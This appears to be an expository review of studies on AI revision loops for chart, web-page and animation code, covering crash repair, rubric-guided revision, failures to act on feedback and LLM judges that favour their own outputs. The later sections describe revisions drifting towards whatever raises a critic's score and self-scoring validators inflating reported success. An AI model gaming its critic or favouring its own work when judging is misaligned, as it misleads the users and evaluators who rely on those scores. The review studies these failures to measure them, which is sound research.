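Crash repair doesn't require a vision model. In *VisCoder2*, Ni, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested crash repair on its own, using 888 drawing tasks in eight languages, including Python, LaTeX and LilyPond, a language for musical scores. When a program failed, the model received the request, the failed code and part of the error log, and had up to three rounds to fix the program. It did not revise programs that already ran.

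With these logs, GPT-4.1's render success rate rose from 63.4% to 82.4%. The logs helped much more in LaTeX than in SVG. In LaTeX, only 31.3% of the first programs ran. Repair raised this to 66.1%, and the average score for visual resemblance rose roughly in proportion, from 18 to 38 out of 100. In SVG, 95.4% of the programs ran at the first attempt, so there were few crashes to repair, and the visual score stayed at 45. That score left plenty of room for improvement, but a drawing that runs and looks wrong produces no error message. Ni and colleagues attribute some of the low SVG scores to differences between rendering libraries, so the room for improvement may be smaller than the score suggests.

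A result like the LaTeX one would be easy to misread in a study of visual feedback, because a loop that returned both error messages and screenshots could double its visual score this way even if the screenshots contributed nothing.

Some crashes are much easier to repair than others. With a 32-billion-parameter model that Ni and colleagues trained, Python errors from invalid calls or arguments fell from 13 to 3, and LaTeX failures in the renderer or its packages fell from 27 to 6. LaTeX errors involving undefined variables fell only from 28 to 23. An error log names the undefined variable, but the model still has to work out what that variable should have contained. *VisCoder* (2025) used the same procedure on three Python plotting libraries and found that the first round usually brought the largest gain, and that even GPT-4o still had some crashes after the third.

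### React projects in 1D-Bench

*1D-Bench* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) combines the two kinds of repair in a task that professional developers do every day. The benchmark contains 204 designs from Alibaba's e-commerce business. For each design, the model receives a picture and a description of the design's parts, which was exported from the design software and may contain errors. It must use these to write a project in React, a widely used library for building web interfaces out of components.

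A React project is more fragile than a plain web page, because build software has to assemble its files before a browser can display anything, and one missing file can stop the build. After each round, the model receives the error log if the page failed to render; otherwise it receives a screenshot, a map of the pixels that differ from the design and a similarity score.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a page for reviewing a restaurant. The code referred to a bottom bar that Claude had never written and a style file that did not exist, so the page failed to build. The log showed where both errors were, and Claude wrote the three missing files in the next round.

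Xu and colleagues calculate the final score as

final score = mean similarity × render success rate

where mean similarity covers only the pages that rendered in the final round. With S for mean similarity, R for the render success rate, and the subscripts 0 and 1 for single-round and multi-round generation, the change in the score splits into two parts:

S₁R₁ − S₀R₀ = S₀(R₁ − R₀) + R₁(S₁ − S₀)

The first part is the gain from more pages rendering, and the second is the gain from higher similarity. GPT-5.2's score rose from 49.8 to 79.1, which splits as follows:

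78.3 × (0.932 − 0.636) + 0.932 × (84.9 − 78.3) ≈ 23 + 6 = 29

About 23 of the 29 points therefore came from projects that had previously failed to render. The split depends slightly on which change one counts first, and the other order gives 25 and 4. The same calculation for all five models gives:

| Model | Mean similarity | Render success rate | Final score | Points from rendering | Points from similarity |
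|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.3 → 84.9 | 63.6% → 93.2% | 49.8 → 79.1 | +23.2 | +6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 90.9% → 97.7% | 74.0 → 80.4 | +5.5 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 62.3 → 63.5 | 94.7% → 97.4% | 59.0 → 61.9 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.6 → 81.3 | 100% → 97.7% | 79.6 → 79.5 | −1.8 | +1.7 |
| GLM-4.6V | 54.0 → 77.0 | 6.8% → 6.8% | 3.7 → 5.2 | 0.0 | +1.6 |

All of Gemini 3 Pro's projects rendered at the first attempt, so it had no crashes to repair. Its pages became slightly more similar to the designs, but its render rate fell by 2.3 points, and the two changes cancelled out. A developer could avoid this loss by keeping the last version that rendered, but the benchmark scores only the final version.

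GPT-5.2 had the most room to improve, and its large gain is partly due to how many of its first projects failed. It ended up about level with Gemini, which had started 30 points ahead. On plain web pages, where builds do not fail, GPT-5.2 gained only about half a point from the screenshot loop that Xiao and colleagues tested. The two benchmarks measure resemblance differently and give different feedback, so crashes may not explain the whole difference.

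### Averages over different pages

The average similarities before and after revision cover different sets of pages. Rescued pages that are easy to copy raise the mean even if no other page has changed, while difficult ones can lower it even if every other page has improved. The last column of the table therefore mixes real visual improvement with changes in which pages are counted. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same charts.

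The 1D-Bench figures allow a partial check on how far a change in the set of pages could explain the results. The published success rates do not correspond to whole numbers of pages out of the full 204, but they do match 44 designs for four of the models and 38 for Qwen, so the results may come from a smaller set. If so, GPT-5.2 rendered 28 pages at first and 41 at the end. If the original 28 had not changed, the 13 new pages would need an average similarity of about 99 out of 100 to produce the reported mean, and no model averaged above 85. Assuming that all 28 still rendered, at least some of them must have become more like their designs.

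Gemini's drop in render success would be a single page out of 44. Losing that page could explain the whole rise in mean similarity only if it had scored about 6 out of 100, so most of the improvement in the other pages was probably real. But one failed page is too little evidence that revision tends to break Gemini's projects. Claude's similarity gain is harder to interpret because three additional pages averaging about 93 would fully explain it, and that average is high but possible. GLM-4.6V rendered only three pages, so its 23-point rise is very weak evidence of improvement.

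### When revision improves appearance

Both studies used models that now have successors. If the newer models' code crashes less often, a loop has less to gain from repairing crashes, and the value of a further round depends more on whether it improves images that already render. Visual errors are common. *VisEditBench* (2026), a benchmark for editing chart code, examined 500 outputs and found that a recurring failure was a chart that ran but did not satisfy the request, often because labels still overlapped or the legend was in the wrong place.

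The same study provides some evidence that feedback can help with appearance. Its editing agent, running on GPT-4o, succeeded at 62.9% of the tasks that involved matching the style of a reference chart, compared with 41.4% without the refinement step.

*Simple Test-Time Refinement for Plot-to-Code Generation via Visual-Code Diagnostics*, published last month, suggests that the quality of the critic affects which kind of repair takes place. Guo and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B to write the chart code and a small 2-billion-parameter model as the critic. With an untrained critic, the share of scripts that ran rose from 77.8% to 85.6%, but GPT-4o's rating of the charts' resemblance to the originals rose only from 64.4 to 65.7. The untrained critic seems to have helped mainly with simple execution problems. After they trained it to recognize and locate faults in charts, 90.0% of scripts ran and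 the resemblance rating was 71.8.

When GPT-4o wrote the code, there were few crashes to repair. The trained critic raised the share of scripts that ran from 92.4% to 93.3%, while the low-level score rose six points, from 81.6 to 87.6. The additional running scripts can explain only about one of those six points, so most of the gain must have come from charts that already rendered. This makes it one of the clearest cases of revision improving appearance. However, the gain depended on a reference image, and the critic was trained on data from the same kind of task.

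The same critic made results much worse when the generator was ChartMaster-7B, a model trained to write chart code in one pass. The share of its scripts that ran fell from 93.7% to 71.9%, and its low-level score fell from 79.4 to 63.4. Untrained critics also made its results worse. Guo and colleagues then gave ChartMaster correct, human-written diagnoses that located each fault in the code, but it still failed to make the repairs in the cases they inspected. They suspect that its one-pass training had weakened its ability to follow instructions and edit existing code.

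## Why later repairs can undo earlier ones

A revision can also make the requested repair but damage something else. This happened in about a third of the charts that Qwen3-VL-235B made worse. Web pages are especially prone to this because the position of almost every element depends on the size of another.

### How one edit moves the rest of the page

Suppose a page has a container 1,200 pixels wide that holds a full-width banner, a row of three cards that each take up a third of the width, and a footer. In the target design, the banner is only 960 pixels wide, while the cards and footer are already right. The critic correctly reports that the banner is too wide, and the generator changes the container's width from 1,200 to 960 pixels.

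The banner now matches, but each card has shrunk from 400 pixels to 320, so a caption with 700 pixels of text needs three lines instead of two. If each line is 24 pixels high, the row grows by 24 pixels and pushes the footer down by the same amount. Fixing the banner has therefore spoiled four other elements. In the next round the critic may report that the cards are too narrow, and if the generator widens the container again, the banner will be too wide again. Changing the banner's own width would have avoided this, but the critic had reported only that the banner was too wide.

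Repairing one part of a page can damage others, a problem that Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2026) call *visual repair coupling* in *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation*. Changing one line of code can alter half the screen, whereas an edit to an essay changes only the edited text. In one of their examples, a model tried to put a grey bar at the bottom of a page into the right container. The revision introduced errors in the scale of the page, the length of the bar and the background colour of another container.

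Xiao and colleagues found that one round of screenshot feedback introduced errors into nearly 15 previously correct elements per page. They didn't count new errors in elements that already had one, so the total damage was probably greater.

### Fifteen rounds of plain revision

In the same paper, published in August, Xiong and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 copy web pages from screenshots and then revise them for 15 rounds. In each round the model received the target, its latest code and a render of that code, and was told to make the page match more closely. The pages came from Design2Code and UI2Code-Real, a set of 115 pages collected from the web. GPT-5.2 also scored each page's resemblance to the target from 0 to 100.

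On UI2Code-Real, GPT-5.4 gained 2.15 points by round 2 but then declined, finishing 0.20 below its first draft. GPT-5.2 gained at most 0.94 points and finished 0.34 above its first draft. The results on Design2Code were worse. GPT-5.4 gained 0.76 points in the first round but finished 1.82 below its first draft. All 15 of GPT-5.2's revisions scored below its first draft, the last by 2.73 points.

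Some of this decline may come from the prompt, which required a complete new page in every round and gave the model no way to answer that the page was good enough. A loop that has to keep editing has more chances to make the page worse. In Xiao and colleagues' screenshot loop, which was shorter and could stop early, GPT-5.2 gained about half a point on Design2Code. They measured resemblance differently, so this gain doesn't contradict the decline.

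*Vision2Code* (2026), a benchmark that covers several kinds of image, found a weaker version of the same pattern. Over three revisions, GPT-5.4 Mini's score fell only slightly, from 3.85 to 3.81, and Qwen3.5-9B's rose only slightly, from 1.60 to 1.63. The paper suggests an explanation that doesn't require any coupling: after the first draft, the hard part is identifying exactly what is wrong with the render, and a model without a separate critic may keep modifying a structure that was wrong from the start.

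Revision also seems much safer when the goal is a working application. *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026) tested coding agents that kept correcting an application until it passed validation, which took an average of 0.33 to 3.33 corrective rounds per project. Corrections rarely broke anything that had worked, and when they did, the cause was often a change that spread across several components. But the study counted violated requirements, so it probably would not have counted a footer placed 24 pixels too low.

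### Good first drafts have more to lose

Xiong and colleagues also ran ten rounds of plain revision with six models, adding the 80 harder pages of Design2Code-HARD. The table gives the average scores of the first drafts and of the pages after the tenth round.

| Model | UI2Code-Real | Design2Code | Design2Code-HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4 → 85.6 | 86.9 → 85.8 | 79.8 → 78.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.6 → 82.5 | 86.4 → 83.9 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
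| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3 → 75.5 | 83.0 → 83.3 | 79.8 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.2 → 68.6 | 79.6 → 81.3 | 78.0 → 84.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.9 → 69.8 | 70.3 → 73.6 | 72.0 → 76.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 73.3 → 75.1 | 80.6 → 81.6 | 81.3 → 82.5 |

The three Qwen models improved on every benchmark, and none reached its best score before round 7. The GPT and Claude models reached theirs at round 3 on average. On the hard pages, Qwen3-VL-32B started below both GPT models and finished above them.

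The gain depended a good deal on the first draft's score. In the eight cases where the first drafts averaged below 79.7, revision added at least 1.7 points. In the other ten, it added at most 1.2 and lowered the score in four. But the starting score can't explain all of the difference. On the hard pages, Qwen3.6 started at 81.3 and gained 1.2 points, while GPT-5.4 started at 79.8 and lost 1.8.

The break-even rule explains why revising a good draft is risky, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives a clear example from text tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, tested on school mathematics, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, tested on yes-or-no questions about a passage, each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The small model also changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the large model. Yet the small model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage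 points, while the large model's fell by 1.1. The small model started with only 230 right answers and lost 44 of them while gaining 381. The large model started with 2,921 and lost 159 while gaining 122.

*MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, reports that self-correction lowered accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. When models changed right answers to wrong ones, 69.6% of those changes happened because the model found a problem that did not exist.

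The same reasoning applies to the elements of a web page, even though the page as a whole is never simply right or wrong. If 95 of 100 elements match the target, a careless edit is far more likely to change a correct element than a faulty one. The few remaining faults may also be harder to repair, though Li suggested this on little evidence.

Strong models may also edit more than they need to. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) planted one or two small bugs in working programs and compared each repair with the smallest possible one. Several leading models, including GPT-5.5, fixed the bugs but changed far more code than necessary, for instance by adding defensive checks or rewriting how data moved through the program. Tests can show that such a rewrite did no harm to an ordinary program, but on a web page, each unnecessary change to a width or margin could move an element that was already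 in the right place.

### Repairing one fault at a time

To limit this damage, Xiong and colleagues propose RubSE, short for rubric-guided self-evolution. A rubric here is a short note with a title, a type and a description of one fault and its remedy. There are five types: layout, spacing, typography, styling, and missing or superfluous elements. Each round has four steps:

1. The model compares the page with the target and proposes three to eight faults, each with a type. The types are there to stop it from listing six versions of the most obvious fault, such as a glaring colour.
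2. In a separate call, the model selects the one fault whose repair would improve the page most, and it favours faults that a small, well-defined change can fix.
3. The generator revises the page with the selected fault as its checklist.
4. The system adds the selected fault to a history. In the next round, the model must propose faults that are not already in the history, even in different words.

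In the notation of the basic loop, fₜ is now a description of a single fault instead of an open-ended critique. This restriction is fairly loose, because the generator still writes out the whole page and is still prompted to compare it with the target and identify the main mismatches, so it can change other things. The history is also crude, since it includes every fault the generator tried to repair, whether or not the repair worked.

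Xiong and colleagues follow GPT-5.2 round by round as it copies a page with a line chart and a pop-up cookie notice. Under plain revision, round 5 corrected a switch's colour and the top bar's length but distorted the notice's size. Later rounds kept changing the notice and never got it right. RubSE did not prevent such side effects either. In round 4, adjusting the chart's scale pushed the notice out of position, but the next round put it back.

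### What RubSE gains

After ten rounds, pages revised with RubSE scored 1.20 points higher on average than pages from plain revision. The advantage was 1.90 points for the GPT and Claude models and 0.50 for the Qwen models. Qwen3-VL-32B did better with plain revision on two of the three benchmarks. The gap was larger on the hard pages, where it scored 84.4 with plain revision and 82.0 with RubSE.

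For the strongest models, much of RubSE's advantage came from avoiding losses. On Design2Code, GPT-5.2's first drafts scored 86.4, and its final versions scored 87.2 with RubSE and 83.9 without it. Even the 0.8-point gain over the first drafts is uncertain, because the judge also rated each page from 1 to 7 on five separate aspects, and the average of those ratings fell from 5.59 to 5.43. The gains were clearer on UI2Code-Real, where RubSE improved on the first drafts by 2.5 points for GPT-5.4, 3.4 for GPT-5.2 and 4.3 for Claude.

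Plain revision would avoid some of its losses if it kept the best version of each page. But when Xiong and colleagues compared each method at its best round, RubSE still usually did better.

Averages also hide large drops on individual pages. Xiong and colleagues define a *collapse* as a drop between two consecutive rounds of at least 8 points in the overall score and at least 0.35 in the average aspect rating. A page recovers if, in a later round, its overall score returns to within 2 points of its value before the drop and its average aspect rating to within 0.10. The recovery rate is the share of collapsed pages that recovered from all their collapses by the last round. The last column is the share of all pages with an unrecovered collapse, calculated by multiplying the collapse rate by the share of collapsed pages that did not recover.

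| Model | Collapsed, plain → RubSE | Recovered, plain → RubSE | Never fully recovered, plain → RubSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% → 11.2% | 18.5% → 50.0% | 15% → 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.8% → 13.5% | 26.2% → 24.2% | 15% → 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% → 13.8% | 17.3% → 24.1% | 15% → 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.5% → 15.3% | 23.1% → 22.6% | 9% → 12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.9% → 19.4% | 21.2% → 23.5% | 14% → 15% |
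| Qwen3.6-35B | 14.9% → 19.6% | 26.2% → 44.4% | 11% → 11% |

Under plain revision, 11% to 21% of pages collapsed at some point, and roughly four in five of those never fully recovered. RubSE reduced the damage for the GPT and Claude models. With the Qwen models, collapses became more frequent and the share that were lasting either rose or hardly changed, so any gains those models made with RubSE must have come from better results on other pages. Coupling may not cause every collapse, since a revision can also introduce a coding error that stops the page from displaying, and RubSE has no step for fixing such errors.

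Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on UI2Code-Real with parts of the method removed. When the generator received all the proposed faults at once, or one picked at random, early rounds did slightly better than plain revision, but later rounds were unstable and sometimes lost the gain. Without the history, the page still improved steadily, but by less. The stability therefore seems to come from choosing a single important fault, while the history mainly keeps the model from working on the same thing repeatedly.

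The extra calls raised the cost of a round with GPT-5.4 from 7.4 cents for plain revision to 11.9 cents. Asking for the proposals and the selection in one call saved 14% of the cost but reduced the improvement after ten rounds by half a point. With Qwen3.5-9B on a single graphics processor, RubSE took only 2.5% longer, because most of the time goes into writing the page and the added calls produce little text. Spending the same money on more rounds of plain revision would not have helped the GPT models, because their scores were already falling.

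### Criticism from a stronger model

Xiong and colleagues tested the three Qwen models on UI2Code-Real, with each model writing its own code. The models improved more when GPT-5.4 proposed and selected the faults than when they did so themselves, and the difference was largest in the early rounds.

GPT-5.4's notes were about as long as the Qwen models' but focused more on page structure and less on exact values. Across the benchmarks, about 90% of GPT-5.4's notes mentioned the overall structure of the page, compared with about 70% of the Qwen models'. Only 7% of GPT-5.4's notes contained a pixel value, colour code or other constant, compared with 35% to 46% of the Qwen models'. For example, GPT-5.4 might point out that a large region of the page was missing, while a Qwen model might ask for a thinner underline on the selected tab.

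This only appears to conflict with the TikZ study, in which useful criticism was detailed and specified what to change. A precise remark about an underline is of little use when the page is missing its sidebar. GPT-5.4's notes still described a fault and its remedy, and 77% to 82% of them used language that called for a particular action, compared with 50% to 65% of the Qwen models' notes.

Choosing poor targets also seems to explain why Qwen3-VL-32B did not benefit consistently from RubSE. About 27% of the faults it proposed concerned spacing, compared with 9% to 13% for the other two Qwen models. Only 2% concerned missing or superfluous elements, compared with 8% to 9% for the others. The selection step corrected part of this imbalance. When GPT-5.4 critiqued its pages instead, Qwen3-VL-32B did clearly better than with plain revision, so it could evidently make larger repairs when directed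 to them.

### The judge and the human check

GPT-5.2 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and GPT-5.4 is closely related to it. A bias toward its own output can't easily explain why GPT-5.2 scored its own revisions lower than its first drafts, because it wrote both. That bias could have affected the comparison between models, however, and GPT-5.2 may also have rated GPT-5.4's criticism favorably because it would have identified the same faults.

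The scores were fairly stable when Xiong and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge the first and last pages again. The measured improvement varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.82 points, so differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points, such as Claude's advantage from RubSE on the two Design2Code sets, mean little. The researchers also inspected 60 pairs of consecutive versions by hand, and in 47 of them the aspect ratings had moved in the direction they expected.

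Two of RubSE's authors compared the final pages from RubSE and plain revision for 60 designs in UI2Code-Real. With GPT-5.2 as the generator, they preferred RubSE's page for 39 designs and the plain-revision page for 17, with 4 ties. With GPT-5.4, the split was 35 to 15, with 10 ties. Neither result is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.005 and 0.007), although raters who had no part in the method would be more convincing. The comparison supports the claim that RubSE beats plain revision, but it left out the first drafts, so it doesn't confirm that plain revision made the pages worse. That claim rests on GPT-5.2's scores.

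### When correct feedback is not carried out

RubSE helps only if the generator makes the repair the model selected. Two studies of text tasks tested how reliably models follow good feedback.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick (both long since superseded), on nine tasks ranging from trivia to competition mathematics. When a model answered a question incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake and the model tried again, up to ten times. GPT-4.1 mini could see the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but a filter removed the final answer from its explanation.

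Explanations helped a great deal. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick finished at 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. But every model levelled off below the accuracy Jiang and colleagues calculated it would reach if it acted on all the good feedback. On AIME, even the best models stopped 15% to 25% short of that accuracy.

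Jiang and colleagues then had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that the two Claude versions never solved. It attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures, depending on the task, to not acting on clear and accurate feedback, and human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options even after being told they were wrong. Making the sampling more random helped little. Discarding answers that the model had already tried helped more, but did not eliminate the failures. The models' confidence in their first answers did not predict which ones they would fail to correct.

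Written explanations can still be vague or mistaken. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) avoids this problem by using requirements that a program can check completely. One task asks for a text with an exact number of words that also includes certain phrases. After each draft, the program reports the current count, the target, how many words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. A second task prescribes where particular words must appear, and a third prescribes how many sentences to write and which words to avoid. The study gave 19 models 480 cases of each task and allowed up to eight revisions per case.

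Final success averaged 55.5%, ranging from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The most capable models therefore carry out exact feedback, though sometimes only over several revisions. On the exact-length task, 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts met the requirements, rising to 32% after one revision, 63% after two and 96% after four.

The differences between models came partly from how they revised drafts. Starting from the same drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B eventually succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%. Each model missed the target in its own way. Qwen3 32B, for example, tended to remove too many words and add too few.

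Failed attempts usually got stuck, and depending on the task, 79% to 90% of them repeated an earlier draft exactly. Sometimes the model alternated between versions, like the generator that narrows and widens a container, but more often it ended by returning the same draft several times. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tried removing all but the latest drafts and feedback from the conversation. On the exact-length task, this raised GLM-4 9B's chance of writing something new by 49 percentage points, but its final success rate by only 5 points, to 8.3%. On other tasks, removing the history sometimes made repetition more likely.

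Both studies stop revising once an answer is correct, so they measure failure to repair but not damage to correct work. Revising a web page carries both risks. The closest thing to exact feedback for web pages is Xiao and colleagues' list of measured differences with code locations. Given that list, GPT-5.2 still left nearly half of the differences unrepaired after one round and damaged some elements that had been correct. Some of the shortfall came from the feedback, because a manual check of 250 elements found that the code location was good enough to act on in only 73.2% of cases. Further rounds finished correcting GPT-5.6 Sol's word counts, but in the five-round test the score hardly changed after the first repair.

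## How self-critique can reinforce a mistake

If the generator fails to follow good advice, the fault remains. Bad advice is more dangerous because each round can take the program further from what the user wanted while the critic's feedback indicates progress. This can happen in four ways. The critic may misread the request just as the generator did and approve the resulting fault. It may rate a picture more highly because the same model produced it. It may apply a rule that doesn't fit the task and reject correct work. Or the revisions may drift towards whatever raises the critic's score without improving the picture.

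### A physics critic that writes its own criteria

In the animation system Shende and Camburn described in February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does nearly all the work, divided among four agents with different instructions. The first agent turns a request such as "show me electromagnetic wave propagation" into a description of moving objects and the physics behind them. The second turns that description into technical requirements. It rescales quantities so that a viewer can follow them (a wave might cross the screen at 0.01 to 1 unit per second) and writes the criteria the finished animation has to meet. The third writes Python code and has up to five attempts to fix a script that crashes, runs for more than 30 seconds or draws nothing.

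The fourth agent, the validator, runs the animation, and Sonnet judges eight frames from it against the criteria. Sonnet also outputs a confidence level for each verdict, and the system turns the verdicts into an accuracy score. If the score is below 85%, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 determines whether the requirements or the code caused the problem and sends the feedback to the agent responsible. The loop stops when the score reaches 85%, after three rounds without improvement, or after ten rounds overall. The system then returns the highest-scoring version. Most scenarios needed only one or two rounds.

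The routing is sensible, since a wave that moves too slowly may need different parameters rather than different code. But Haiku can attribute a failure only to the requirements or the code, not to the criterion. One agent writes both the requirements and the criteria from the same description, and in the published pseudocode the validator doesn't receive the user's original request. If that agent misinterprets the request, the code can meet the mistaken criteria and the wrong animation will pass.

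In one scenario, the validator used the wrong criterion. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that react and spread, forming spots and stripes. Such a system loses energy by design, but the validator required it to conserve energy and scored the animation below the threshold. Shende and Camburn consider the animation correct and attribute the low score to the validator, which they say currently assumes that every system conserves energy. A generator could have satisfied this criticism only by breaking the simulation. It is also unclear how a model could have measured energy from eight pictures of coloured spots.

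The validator made a different mistake with double-diffusive convection, in which heat and salt spread through a fluid at different rates. The flow changes gradually, and the vision model at first classified it as static. The animation passed after several rounds, but Shende and Camburn don't report what changed. The generator may have sped up the flow, which would make the animation easier to follow without making it more accurate. An ordinary program could have checked for motion by subtracting the first frame from the last.

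### What the 91% measures

The finished animations averaged 91% accuracy over seven scenarios, six of which (86%) reached the threshold. These figures come from the same validator that guides the revisions and decides when to stop them. A loop that keeps revising until a score passes 85% will mostly report scores above 85%, whatever the score measures, and returning the highest-scoring version raises the average further. The validator underrated the Gray–Scott animation, and nobody measured how often it overrated animations. Two newer models that Zhu and colleagues tested, also with eight frames, seem to have accepted nearly all the failed animations.

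For comparison, Shende and Camburn cite a success rate of about 40% for code written in a single attempt, from a 2023 study in which Ali-Dib and Menou gave GPT-4 PhD-level problems in computational physics. The model, the problems and the way of judging success all differed, so the gap between 40% and 91% doesn't measure what visual feedback adds. Results also vary widely with the test. On the 52 physics concepts in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, the best of ten models averaged 21.5%. A fair baseline would be Sonnet 4.5 without the loop on the same seven scenarios, with someone else scoring both sets of animations.

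The side-by-side images are better evidence, because a reader can inspect them without trusting the validator. They compare the full system with a single direct call to a model in four scenarios:

- In a fluid simulation, the single call produced a static flow, while the full system's flow shed the expected vortices.
- In an electromagnetic simulation, the single call's wave broke up into a checkerboard, a familiar sign of numerical instability. The full system drew smooth concentric waves.
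- In a heat simulation, the single call's result looked plausible but showed the final steady state, when the task was to show the heat spreading over time.
- For a chart of population growth, the two results were about equally good.

The full system can avoid some gross failures that a single call produces. Four examples can't show how often it does so, and the fluid and heat simulations aren't among the paper's ten listed test scenarios. The images don't isolate the effect of looking at the frames either, because the single call also lacked the rewritten request, the rescaled parameters and the crash repair. A written requirement to show heat spreading over time might have prevented the heat error without any visual check.

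Shende and Camburn call these results preliminary, describe the image comparison as qualitative, and say that larger controlled studies are needed to establish statistical significance. They still conclude that the results validate their hypothesis that the loop outperforms single-attempt generation. The evidence is too limited to validate the hypothesis, though it may well be true.

### When the generator and critic share a misunderstanding

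*Unison* (2026), a benchmark for models that both interpret and generate images, gives the example of a model that counts six people in a picture of five and then draws six. The drawing matches the model's count, but both are wrong. *Unison* calls this "spurious consistency" and gives no credit for it.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) measures how misreading a request affects a repair loop. It uses MOOSE, an engineering simulator whose input files list the terms of the equations to solve, the boundary conditions and the coefficients. The benchmark has 220 written requests, each with an expert's solution. GPT-6 Sol, with its reasoning turned off, first wrote down the problem it understood the request to describe and then wrote the input file. Of its files, 143 ran, but 97 of those (68%) specified a different problem from the expert's. For GPT-6.1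 Terra, the share was 30%.

Because the files list the equations explicitly, an ordinary program can compare a file with a specification item by item. Song and colleagues tested their program on the experts' files. It accepted all 962 rewrites that left the physics unchanged. It accepted none of the 1,313 changes to the physics, flagging 1,286 and reporting the other 27 as unresolved or unreadable.

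Song and colleagues then gave each model one chance to repair its file. They either told the model to check the file against the request and the model's own specification, or gave it a report from the program, which compared the file with that same specification. The scores below are the weighted share of checks that a file passed when they compared it with the expert's solution.

| Model | First version | Change after self-check | Change after program's report |
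|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.811 | +0.004 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.620 | +0.005 | −0.013 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.759 | +0.004 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.798 | +0.018 | +0.042 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.793 | +0.021 | +0.004 |

The self-checks changed little. The program's reports accurately compared the files with the specifications, but the specifications contained errors, so the reports made three models' files worse. In 28 of the 35 cases where GPT-5.4 mini's score fell, the report flagged a mismatch with the mistaken specification, the model removed the mismatch, and the file had new errors afterward. Running the code wouldn't have exposed this problem, because for most of these models, more files ran after the reports than after the self-checks.

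To confirm the cause, Song and colleagues corrected the three models' specifications in stages. With each correction, the report became more useful relative to the self-check, going from 0.018 to 0.048 behind to 0.012 to 0.047 ahead. When the specification is wrong, a precise critic can do more harm than a vague one because the generator can carry out precise instructions. The experiment didn't involve images, but a physics critic that judges frames against a model's own criteria also depends on those criteria being correct.

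### Do models favor their own work?

The early evidence comes from text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to choose between pairs of news summaries, one of which the judging model had written. If two models judged the same pairs without bias, the rates at which they preferred their own summaries would add up to 100%. The totals were higher, so at least some of the preference was bias. The choices were also unstable, since swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

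GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing better, the models' preference for that writing grew roughly in proportion. This suggests that self-recognition contributes to the preference, although the researchers say the correlation doesn't prove it.

A good model may also prefer its own answer because it is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) counts the preference as harmful only when the model's own answer is objectively worse, and finds that much of the preference among capable models is legitimate. But when stronger models were wrong, they were more biased towards their own answers than weaker models were, which is a problem for self-correction because its purpose is to fix wrong first answers. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced the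 harmful preference.

A model's preference for its own code can come from the code's style. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had models choose between two short Python solutions without being told which model wrote them. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own solution to DeepSeek-V3's 75% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Claude's solutions usually contained documentation, and Claude also tended to prefer documented code by other models. After the researchers removed comments, documentation and type annotations and standardized the variable names, Claude chose its own solution no more often than Gemini did. GPT-5 showed no preference for its own code in the one pairing tested.

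Vision-language models show a similar bias when they judge text about images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 photographs and score all the captions. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions scored overall, they found that all 12 favored their own captions. Some also favored captions by related models, such as others in the LLaVA family. Most of the 12 are small open models, and the newest large one is Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025.

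A model could recognize its own phrasing in a caption. A rendered chart may carry fewer clues to which model wrote the code, although a model's usual colours and layouts could still identify it. Measuring self-preference for renders would require two models to judge both their own drawings and each other's. Reux and colleagues ran three of these four combinations in the TikZ study. When the critics saw only the images, Qwen's scores for its own drawings correlated with human ratings at 0.487, compared with 0.709 for Gemini's scores for Qwen's drawings. But Qwen never judged Gemini's drawings, so the results don't show whether the difference comes from favoritism or poor visual perception. Poor perception is a strong possibility, because Qwen did badly on *DiffSpot*, the test of spotting changes to web pages.

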